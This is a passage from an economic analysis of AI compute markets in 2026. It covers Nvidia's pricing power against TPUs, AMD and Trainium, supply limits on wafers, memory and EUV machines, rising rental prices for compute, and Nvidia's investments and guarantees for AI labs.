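Large labs can avoid the markup on cloud rental by buying racks outright from a supplier such as Broadcom, though Google can still charge for its design. According to 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, Broadcom indicated in September that Anthropic had become its customer, with demand for 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028.

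### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

Patel and colleagues also claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without using any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. They argued that Nvidia was protecting its position at the labs by investing in them instead of cutting prices, and they counted the investment as a saving on the chips. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* incorrectly described this saving as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated.

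The 30% appears to come from a plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, or 29% of the $34 billion of computing equipment in each gigawatt.

Nvidia receives shares in return for its investment in OpenAI, which reduces the existing owners' stake. The investment is therefore a discount on chips only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares. If, for each gigawatt, Nvidia paid $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, the discount would be $2 billion, or 6% of the cost of the equipment. OpenAI may also benefit from getting capital sooner or more cheaply than it could elsewhere, but that benefit is separate from a discount on chips.

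Nvidia has also invested less than the plan implied. By August 2026, it had put nearly $50 billion into all the frontier labs, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Even if OpenAI had received all of that money, it would be about $4 billion per gigawatt, or 12% of the equipment cost used in the original estimate. Nvidia may invest more as OpenAI installs the chips.

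It is also unclear how much TPUs influenced Nvidia's investments. Kress gave another reason for them, which is that the labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. Nvidia might have funded a large customer that was short of capital even if Google had never sold a TPU. The 30% is best read as an upper limit on the value of Nvidia's financial help to OpenAI, and Nvidia may not have cut OpenAI's price at all.

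Still, Nvidia has good reasons to prefer equity to lower prices. Patel and colleagues argue that price cuts would reduce its gross margin and alarm its investors. Equity also lets Nvidia choose who benefits. In the quarter to July 2026, it sold $49 billion of data center products to the largest cloud companies and $40 billion to smaller clouds, businesses and governments, few of which want to design chips. A 10% price cut for everyone would have cost Nvidia about $9 billion that quarter, and $4 billion of that would have gone to customers with few alternatives.

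### AMD's share warrants

AMD has offered a more obvious discount. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. Meta received warrants for the same number of shares in February 2026, also alongside a 6-gigawatt order. The warrants vest in stages as the customer takes delivery and as AMD's share price reaches set levels, up to $600.

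Customers earn about 27 million AMD shares per gigawatt. At $200 a share, close to AMD's price just after the OpenAI announcement, those shares would be worth $5.3 billion. If AMD's products cost as much per gigawatt as the $22 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated for Nvidia's, the shares would amount to a 24% discount. At $600 a share, the discount would be 73%, but customers get all the shares only if AMD's stock reaches that price, so their expected value on the day of the deal was much lower than the $600 figure suggests.

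AMD's warrants let its customers buy AMD shares for almost nothing, whereas Nvidia pays for the shares it receives from OpenAI. The warrants are a real price cut, funded by AMD's other shareholders, and US accounting rules treat their value as a reduction in AMD's revenue. They suggest that a challenger has to charge substantially less to win a very large order. But some of the discount compensates the buyer for weaker software and the risk of depending on a less proven supplier, so the saving on effective FLOP is smaller than the discount.

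### Trainium and the labs' own chips

Amazon's Trainium chips have a narrower advantage. According to SemiAnalysis, Trainium2 is behind Nvidia's systems in many ways but offers more memory bandwidth per dollar of total cost. That suits reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, because chips generating text often wait for data from memory. Anthropic had a large role in the design, and one Amazon campus was due to hold just under a million of the chips. A chip that is worse overall can therefore be cheaper for a particular job, if the buyer has enough of that work to fill a data center. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it.

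Amazon also combines chip sales with equity. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of Anthropic's finances from public records, describes an April 2026 agreement under which Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The agreement covers Trainium chips and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and may invest up to $20 billion more. Rival suppliers are competing with Nvidia through financing as well as price, which makes the real price of their chips hard to observe.

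The labs are also developing their own chips. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) says that Anthropic is helping to design an inference chip, reportedly with Samsung as the manufacturer. OpenAI has a chip called Jalapeño, which it has compared favorably with Blackwell. When an analyst asked about these projects in August, Huang replied that many custom chips handle only inference for a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work and in any cloud.

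Even an inference chip can lower the cost of training indirectly, by freeing GPUs that were serving users and by strengthening the lab's position in negotiations with Nvidia. The potential savings also justify a large design budget. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a 10% saving on compute would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. The lab still has to pay a manufacturer, the memory makers and usually a design partner.

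### Nvidia's pricing power in late 2026

By autumn 2026, some observers thought these alternatives were starting to matter. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) pointed to the mix of chips that Anthropic described in the filing for its share sale.

Nvidia's own prices, by contrast, are rising. Prices for servers containing its AI chips are due to rise in early 2027, in many cases by more than 15%, according to CNA's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

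Nvidia's profit on each product will probably rise next year, even though it expects a lower margin. A product that sells for $100 at a 75% margin earns a gross profit of $75. If the price rises by 15% and the margin settles at 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast, the gross profit is about $83. Any price increase above about 3.5% would raise it. Nvidia's price increases may therefore more than cover its higher costs in dollars, though not by enough to maintain its margin. A company losing customers to cheaper rivals could not easily raise its profit per product this way, so the lower margin is probably not a sign of competition.

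There is no sign that Nvidia is losing business, either. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. TPUs may have kept Nvidia's prices from rising further, but they haven't brought them down.

Competition can also make compute cheaper without reducing Nvidia's margin, if it pushes Nvidia to improve its chips faster. Ironwood's advantage is over Blackwell, which Nvidia is now replacing with Vera Rubin. SemiAnalysis warned, according to The Decoder, that Rubin systems could be cheaper to use than Google's next TPU, even for Google. The comparison may change again, because Google's next inference chip will handle 4-bit numbers, which removes one of Nvidia's current advantages.

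### How far would prices fall?

Stronger competition would probably lower Nvidia's prices by 20% to 45% for the same products. A 45% cut would match what Google's best outside customers pay per peak FLOP, and is about the most Nvidia could cut under the more cautious estimate of its rent. The lower end accounts for the cost of moving software to another chip and for the few large sellers each preferring to keep a high margin over starting a price war. AMD's 24% discount, valued at $200 a share, is near that end. A cut of about a third is a reasonable middle estimate, though it relies a good deal on judgment.

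| Cut in Nvidia's price | Nvidia's gross margin afterwards | Saving on yearly cost of compute | Extra compute for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 10% | 11% |
| 33% | 63% | 16% | 20% |
| 45% | 55% | 22% | 28% |

These savings assume a data center filled with Nvidia's chips, so Google and Anthropic would gain less from a price cut.

The estimates also assume that a dissatisfied customer can find another seller with chips available. Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted in late 2025, and Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least January 2028.

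## Is it the price of chips or their supply that limits frontier labs?

A lower price gives frontier labs more compute only if someone can make the extra chips. A high profit margin on chips holds sales down when factories can expand production, but when factories are full, it mainly affects who keeps the profit and who gets the chips.

### A small chip market

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At a price of $40,000, frontier labs want 20,000 chips and other buyers want 10,000. Each group wants 500 more for every $1,000 cut in the price.

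If factories can expand, a single seller makes the most profit by charging $40,000 per chip. It sells 30,000 chips at a 75% margin and earns $900 million. Halving the price would raise sales to 50,000 chips but cut profit to $500 million, so the seller has no reason to do it unless a competitor forces it to. At $40,000, labs buy 10,000 fewer chips than they would at $20,000.

Now suppose factories can make only 20,000 chips. Buyers want exactly that many at $50,000 each, and labs buy 15,000 of them. Much of the seller's profit is now scarcity rent, which exists because supply can't grow quickly enough to meet demand. If the seller charges less than $50,000, it can't fill every order. The last column of the table assumes it fills the same fraction of each order.

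| Price | Chips that buyers want | Labs' chips if factories can expand | Labs' chips if factories can make only 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| $40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| $10,000 | 60,000 | 35,000 | 11,700 |

When factories are already running at capacity, cutting the price of a chip from $50,000 to $20,000 leaves the labs with 3,000 fewer chips, because buyers who value chips less start buying some of the limited supply. Raising the price again returns those chips to the labs.

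Cloud companies can cancel this effect. One that paid $20,000 for a chip could still charge rent as if it had paid $50,000. Labs would again use 15,000 chips, and the price cut would only move $600 million from the chip seller to the cloud companies.

Labs can also push up the price. If their models earn more and they want 10,000 more chips at every price, the price that balances the market rises to $60,000. At that price, the other buyers drop out and the labs get all 20,000 chips.

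Unfilled orders are a better sign of which market exists than a high margin, because the margin is high in both, at 75% in one and 80% in the other. A seller that holds back output to keep its price up can fill every order it receives at that price, but Nvidia can't fill all of its orders. How many chips a price cut could add during the shortage depends on how quickly Nvidia's suppliers can expand.

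### What stops suppliers from making more chips

The main shortage in 2026 is of advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers build processors. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's newest accelerators all depend on that process, so a rival chip can take sales from Nvidia without adding to the total number of accelerators. TSMC can't quickly add machines because it has run out of clean-room space.

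TSMC considers more than price when it allocates wafers. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel said that TSMC would rather make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's Trainium chips, because it expects the processor business to be steadier. Nvidia got most of the supply by placing firm orders earlier than Google and Amazon did. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

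The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers meant for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that diverting a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more TPUs, if there were enough memory. But getting those wafers depends on what chip designers pay TSMC, not on what they charge customers. By Bernstein's figures for Blackwell, Nvidia could pay twice as much for wafers and lose only about a tenth of its gross profit, so it could outbid phone makers even at a much lower margin.

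Memory is nearly as scarce. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest version takes nearly four times as much. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories until prices rose.

Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, limited production in 2023, but this constraint is now easing. TSMC can outsource some of the work, and Intel offers an alternative method. TSMC also has little reason to build more packaging capacity than it needs for the wafers it can make.

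Later in the decade the limit may be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML makes. A gigawatt of Rubin chips and their memory needs about 2 million passes through such a machine. At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, one machine can do about 590,000 passes a year, so each gigawatt of chips per year needs about 3.5 machines. Together these cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data center, so buyers could easily afford to pay more for them. But ASML would find it hard to make more, because its own suppliers, such as the optics company Carl Zeiss, make complex parts in small numbers and have only a few people who can make them.

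Power is different, because buyers can get more of it by paying more. If combined-cycle gas turbines, the most efficient kind, are sold out, a data center can run on ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Dylan Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an Nvidia H100 chip from $1.40 to only $1.50 an hour.

The table combines these accounts with estimates of construction times by Epoch AI.

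| Input | Situation in 2026 | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | TSMC's 3-nanometer lines full | 2–3 years to build a factory, or 4–5 with planning and permits |
| Memory | Factories over 90% full | About 2 years, with large new factories from late 2027 or 2028 |
| Packaging | Tight but easing | Shorter, since other companies can help |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year | Slightly over 100 a year by 2030 |
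| Data centers and power | Available at a higher cost | 8 months to 3 years |

In 2026 and 2027, the market is much closer to the case where factories are full, so a cut in Nvidia's price would add very few chips.

### How fast can supply grow?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Dylan Patel appeared (they are not related), broke down the roughly threefold yearly growth in compute in a blog post:

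$$1.4 \times 1.2 \times 1.8 \approx 3$$

The factor of 1.4 comes from better chips, the 1.2 from new factories, and the 1.8 from shifting advanced wafers from other devices to AI. ASML's output is consistent with the 1.2, since it would expand the world's stock of 250 to 300 EUV machines by about a quarter in 2026 and by about a sixth in 2030.

AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers can't keep growing 1.8 times a year. Going from 60% to 86% is an increase of only 1.43 times, and going from 86% to 100% is 1.16 times. If the other two factors stay the same, growth in compute would slow to about 2.4 times in 2027, at most 1.95 times in 2028, and about 1.7 times a year after that. The move to TSMC's 2-nanometer process could soften this slowdown, because phone makers are its first customers and AI could take wafers from them there too.

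Dylan Patel's forecast implies almost the same growth as the wafer arithmetic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, he said he expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Those additions grow by factors of 1.67 and 1.4, compared with 1.72 and 1.39 in the wafer arithmetic, leaving out better chips. Both calculations rely on SemiAnalysis's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could still grow faster than the total if their share keeps rising.

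The analyst Ben Thompson blames the chip shortage on TSMC's caution. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and again in 2024, just after ChatGPT had set off a spending boom among the companies that buy from TSMC's customers. TSMC's capital spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

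Thompson thinks TSMC has reason to be cautious. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs come before it sells anything, so a fall in demand would leave TSMC bearing the cost of idle factories. Wei said he was "very nervous" about demand and had spent months checking it with his customers' customers. But by building too little, TSMC passes the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get chips. Thompson argues that only the threat of losing business to Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more.

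He is probably right about why supply is short now, although TSMC's caution looks more mistaken in hindsight than it did in 2023, when the labs were losing money. His remedy also suggests that competition between chip manufacturers would increase chip supply more than competition between designers would. The remedy would be slow, because moving a chip to a new manufacturer takes years.

### What labs will pay for more compute

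If price were holding labs back, they would turn down compute that cost much more than usual. In 2026 they have been accepting it.

Frontier labs can afford expensive compute because their models now earn far more than it costs. Dylan Patel said in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million a year for each megawatt serving users, against a base cost of $10 million to $15 million. At that level, each dollar of compute brought in $3.30 to $5. This is an average at a high point, and the next megawatt might earn less. However, Chiam and colleagues believe that more compute would have allowed Anthropic to add more revenue in February 2026, when its annual revenue rate rose by $6 billion. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to the filing for its share sale (Forlini, 2026).

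The price of old chips is also evidence of a shortage. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an old chip would be worth only as much as the new compute that could replace it. Dylan Patel calculated that, in that case, an H100 renting for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. The rate at which Cottier and colleagues assumed chips lose value also gives about $1 for 2026. Instead, some labs have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that rents on one-year H100 contracts had risen 40% from their low in October 2025.

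Labs have paid the most for capacity that was ready to use. The Next Web reported that Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with supporting processors and memory. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or three to five times the base cost of a GB300. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that it was roughly twice the spot price (the rate for short-term rental without a long contract), which had risen more than 40% since February.

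Part of Google's premium pays for quality. A lab needs a large block of connected chips and enough security to protect its models, and spot rentals rarely offer either. Google was also paying for speed. The Straits Times reported in *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026, title in Singapore dollars) that Google called the deal "bridge capacity" and could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by September 30, with a month's grace. Google would have had little reason to pay this much for Nvidia's chips if it could have made enough TPUs.

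Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is larger, starting at $1.25 billion a month and rising to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared the two companies' filings. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). The firm commitment is much smaller, because either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. A short contract lets SpaceX raise its price if the shortage gets worse and lets Anthropic leave if it eases.

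These deals also show that high prices move chips toward the labs that can bid most. SpaceX trains its own Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's and Google's, but it now makes more than half its money renting compute to those two companies, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Musk has told staff that renting out compute might be more profitable than using it to develop new AI capabilities.

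SpaceX also had a reason besides price to rent data centers to Anthropic. Communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect Colossus 1, the first of them, with SpaceX's other sites, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The chips were therefore worth less to SpaceX than to a lab that could use them at one site.

### Could compute become ten times more expensive?

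Dwarkesh Patel thinks compute could become far more expensive by 2028. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the labs' compute has grown about threefold. If both trends continue, revenue per unit of compute must grow about 3.3-fold a year. That can happen if labs earn higher margins, use a larger share of their compute to serve customers, or charge more to cover a higher price of compute.

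Like Dylan Patel, he expects labs to resist giving customers a larger share. Margins also have little room to rise. At an 80% margin, a lab spends 20 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. If revenue per unit of compute rose 3.3-fold in a year and the price of compute didn't change, the lab would spend only 6 cents, a margin of 94%. He doubts that competition would allow a margin that high. If the margin stayed at 80%, the price of compute would have to rise 3.3-fold in one year and about 11-fold in two.

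He gets a similar result from the value of the work a chip could do. He estimates that if an H100 could run a model as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current spot price.

In such a market, the best models would also have an advantage over cheaper ones. Suppose a task needs $1 of compute, and the best lab adds $2 for its model while a weaker lab adds $1. The better model then costs 50% more ($3 against $2). If the compute rises to $5, the better model costs only 17% more ($7 against $6), so more customers choose it. This is known as the Alchian–Allen effect, and it would help the leading labs outbid everyone else for chips.

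Dylan Patel expects a much smaller rise. He thinks most compute will still rent for less than $20 million per megawatt a year at the end of 2027, at most twice the base cost. Most cloud companies sign a customer before they build, which lets the customer insist on a lower price. Only companies that can build first and sell later, such as SpaceX and Meta, can charge $25 million or more. He also warns that the labs' revenue per megawatt could stall if they keep holding back their strongest models for safety reasons.

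One reader of the blog post also objected that much valuable work has to wait for something physical, such as a drug trial, so smarter software wouldn't be worth a full human salary for that work. The same reader thought the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once software agents had taken over coding. Another reader pointed to Chinese models that customers can run for a fraction of the price.

Dwarkesh Patel himself mentions the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon that a group of metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. Ehrlich lost because the metals became cheaper as people found new supplies and substitutes. Patel replies that compute is harder to replace or expand than metals are. That is true for the next two or three years, but the case for an 11-fold price rise also depends on revenue growing tenfold a year throughout that time, which is much less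 certain. Some buyers already pay two or three times the usual rate for capacity that is ready now. A tenfold rise in the average price by 2028 looks unlikely, because so much compute is under contract at lower prices.

### Who collects the extra money?

Memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, while Nvidia and TSMC barely changed theirs, according to Nishball and colleagues. By then, ordinary memory had become about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so. Accelerator designers will therefore probably have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory in the contracts for 2027 to get more high-bandwidth memory.

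Nishball and colleagues thought Nvidia was charging too little. They put the capital cost of a Vera Rubin system at $38.10 per watt, compared with $37.40 for a GB300 system, although Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. The cost per operation therefore roughly halves between generations, even with Nvidia's margin included.

The Information reported in August that Nvidia's prices would rise by about 17%, more than higher memory costs alone can explain. If Nvidia's margin settles at 72.5% after the increase, each extra dollar of cost adds about $2.40 to the price.

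In the example with full factories, higher costs wouldn't raise the price, because buyers would already be paying as much as the scarce chips were worth to them. The extra cost would come out of the seller's profit, as would a tax on chips. Nvidia can raise prices by more than its costs have risen because it had been charging less than its buyers would pay, and they are now willing to pay more. Higher memory costs give it a reason for the increase that customers will accept.

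Rubin's design makes this easier because the memory beside its general-purpose processor comes in a removable module, which Nvidia can list and price separately. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia pays about $10 per gigabyte for this memory and could reasonably charge $25, a 60% margin. Each processor has 1,536 gigabytes, so at that margin a $1 rise in the cost per gigabyte would add about $1,500 to Nvidia's costs and $3,800 to the customer's bill. They also suggest that a high markup on memory would attract less attention from competition authorities than a higher GPU price.

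If Nvidia cut its prices, labs whose cloud contracts are tied to the cost of building capacity would pay less. But they and their rivals would still be competing for the same number of chips, so they could spend much of the saving on higher bids for capacity like SpaceX's.

### When money was the limit

Until recently, labs often lacked the money to buy more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors to cover their losses until 2026. Dylan Patel says that cloud companies refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and relented after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic bought less compute than it thought it could use because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected.

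For a lab in that position, cheaper chips mean more compute, as long as others don't outbid it for them. H100 rents fell until October 2025, which suggests that older chips, at least, were not very scarce. The newest chips were already scarce, as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said in late 2025 that demand exceeded their supply. Nvidia's margin therefore probably held labs back more in 2024 and most of 2025 than it does now. But total output was still limited then, mainly by packaging and later by power, so a price cut for every buyer would have added less compute than the savings suggest.

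Epoch AI argued in 2025 that shortages of money and of time go together. Investors unsure that a much larger investment will pay off prefer to increase spending in steps and see how each one does. Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute also adds about a year to the time needed to build it, as the lab goes from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centers and finally to needing new chip factories. If the earlier trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the extra delays push that to about 2035.

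Epoch AI expected this slowdown to begin soon, but money has been less of an obstacle than it thought. OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Dylan Patel expected both to end the year with more than 5. Epoch AI's argument about chip factories has held up better, since they take the longest to build and are now the main limit.

High prices eventually bring in more supply. Memory makers are building factories again, and Micron bought an existing one in Taiwan to save time. Carl Zeiss has raised its production plans and now expects to make optics for 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, represents this delay with adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand computing capacity quickly than slowly. If factories catch up with demand around 2029, Nvidia's margin could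 again limit how many chips it sells, as in the example where factories can expand.

How soon suppliers catch up with demand depends partly on who receives the money from today's shortage. Memory makers have taken a large share and are using some of it to build capacity. TSMC and ASML have taken much less, although they make the wafers and machines that are hardest to replace. Nvidia has taken more than any of them, and it can help suppliers expand by paying them in advance.

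## Do Nvidia's profits also speed scaling up?

Nvidia's margin makes compute more expensive, but Nvidia spends some of the money on increasing the supply of compute. It designs faster chips, signs long contracts that encourage suppliers to expand, and helps labs and cloud companies pay for data centers. High margins speed up scaling if this spending adds more compute than Nvidia's customers would have added with the same money.

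Nvidia spends a small part of its gross profit on research. For the six months to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported a gross profit of $133 billion and research spending of $13.4 billion. It also spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and about $46 billion on dividends and share buybacks. Together, these two amounts exceeded the roughly $70 billion of cash its business generated after capital spending, and Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in June.

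### Faster chips

Nvidia used to release a new generation of data center chips about every two years, and now releases a new system about once a year. Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300, came out in 2025, and Vera Rubin followed in August 2026. Kress told investors that month that Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token to one thirty-fifth of Blackwell Ultra's. Her figure is for serving users, and probably for a task that suits Rubin unusually well. SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin does a little over twice the work per watt, which is a better guide to training.

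Buyers keep most of that gain. If equipment cost the same per watt in both generations, a dollar would buy about twice as much compute with Vera Rubin as with Blackwell. SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, adjusted for a 17% rise in Nvidia's prices, give about 1.8 times as much. Nvidia's own figures give about 1.7 times as much, if a one-gigawatt site cost $50 billion with Blackwell and costs $60 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang told investors in August that Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt would keep rising after Vera Rubin.

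Part of the gain comes from TSMC's newer manufacturing process and the memory makers' faster memory, both of which rivals can also buy. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the improvement from manufacturing at about 25% a year. He credited Nvidia's larger gains to redesigning its chips, networks and software together. By his estimate, manufacturing accounts for a factor of 1.25 in the year or so between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for design and memory.

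Rivals would probably have delivered much of that 1.6 anyway, though later and to fewer buyers. Google and Broadcom built a TPU that costs Google less per operation than Blackwell, without Nvidia's research budget. But a small cloud company or a university can't switch to TPUs as easily as Anthropic can. Nvidia's margin also encourages rivals to do their own research, because a custom chip saves its owner more when Nvidia's chips are expensive.

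Over several years, research can matter more than price. Cutting Nvidia's prices by a third would raise compute per dollar by about 20%, but only once. If the cut also slowed the yearly improvement in compute per dollar from 1.4 times to 1.3 times, then after about two and a half years buyers would be getting less compute per dollar than they would have without it.

But Nvidia could afford such a price cut without spending less on research. Charging a third less in the six months to July would have cost it about $59 billion before tax. It could have covered that by spending two thirds less on other companies' shares, share buybacks and dividends.

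Nvidia might still choose to spend less on research if its margin fell, because it would expect less profit from its next chip. But competition would give it a reason to keep spending, since a company that falls behind loses the sale altogether. Nvidia spends only 7.5% of its revenue on research, so even at a 60% margin it would still have a strong reason to keep up.

### Commitments to suppliers

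A memory maker that builds a factory risks having nobody to sell to when the factory opens. If Nvidia commits to buying the memory, Nvidia takes on some of that risk, and the memory maker can borrow against the contract. A prepayment helps the memory maker more, because it gets cash before it delivers anything.

Nvidia relies mainly on commitments, which rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July total consists mainly of long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정's *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (2026). Prepayments are much smaller. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) gave a total of almost $145 billion in May for commitments, inventory and prepayments. Subtracting the $119 billion in commitments leaves about $26 billion, most of it probably inventory.

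Huang told Patel that suppliers expand for Nvidia because they trust it to sell what they make. Some of his commitments were contracts, and others were only forecasts that he shared with suppliers' chief executives. He said this approach had persuaded Micron to invest early in memory for AI and had helped double packaging capacity several times. Packaging did stop being the main bottleneck, although TSMC had its own reasons to expand packaging capacity.

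Some newer agreements clearly add capacity, but they also reserve it for Nvidia. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus makes substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity by the third quarter of 2028.

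Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had committed by July, $179 billion falls due by January 2028. A factory takes two years or more to build, so that money mostly buys output from factories that already existed or were under construction. It therefore affects who gets the parts more than how many are made. No more than the remaining $100 billion, or 36%, could pay for output from factories that suppliers started because of these contracts.

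Even this may overstate the effect. In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) reported that Kress attributed the July increase to rising memory costs, so Nvidia is spending some of the extra money on the same memory at a higher price. Nvidia can also cancel or reschedule some of the agreements before it places firm orders, which gives suppliers less reason to build capacity. Until about 2028, Nvidia's commitments probably take more supply from rivals than they add.

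A high margin makes it safer for Nvidia to commit to buying parts far in advance. Suppose it agrees to buy $100 billion of parts. At a 75% margin, it expects to sell the finished products for $400 billion, so it recovers the cost of the parts even if it sells only a quarter of them. At a 50% margin, it has to sell half. If Nvidia were less profitable, it would probably make smaller or shorter commitments.

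### Money for labs and cloud companies

Nvidia's shares in other companies were worth $99 billion in July 2026, including $24 billion of gains from the previous six months. Nvidia has invested in labs including OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2025, it announced that Anthropic would run on Nvidia systems for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt. Huang defended the investments at the time as a way to ensure that Nvidia's chips power all the top models, according to Fortune (2025).

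Most of Nvidia's other support consists of promises that may never cost it anything:

| Type of support | Amount | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier labs | nearly $50 billion | all of it, by August 2026 |
| Further share purchases, in labs and other companies | $25 billion | outstanding in July 2026 |
| Minimum payments to smaller cloud companies | $36 billion | nothing due before fiscal 2028 |
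| Guarantees for partners | up to $118 billion | nothing by October 25, 2026 |

International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports the guarantee total, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not paid out on any guarantees by that date.

Up to $105 billion of the guarantees supports a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from the developer SB Energy. The leases last 20 years, and lenders may doubt that a young company with large debts will pay for that long. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover part of the rent and electricity. The guarantees take effect in stages as SB Energy completes nine data centers, the first in fiscal 2029. They end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited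 exceptions.

A guarantee like this lowers the price of compute only slightly. Cutting the interest rate on $16 billion of buildings by two percentage points would save $320 million a year per gigawatt, or about 3% of the yearly cost. The guarantee matters more when lenders would otherwise refuse to fund the site. The Ohio guarantee can't have sped up any training so far, because the first building opens in fiscal 2029.

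Nvidia's minimum payments help smaller cloud companies borrow. Nvidia agrees, usually for six years, to pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else wants it. The cloud company can sell that capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia then takes a share of the rental revenue above a set level. These deals get data centers built that banks might otherwise have refused to finance, but they also give Nvidia a reason to prefer high rental prices.

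### Why an investment is not a discount

Suppose a lab buys equipment for $100 that costs Nvidia $25 to make. Nvidia could take $30 off the price, or it could charge the full $100 and buy $30 of new shares in the lab.

| | $30 discount | $30 investment |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's net cash cost | $70 | $70 |
| Shares the lab gives Nvidia | none | $30 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $70 | $100 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 64% | 75% |

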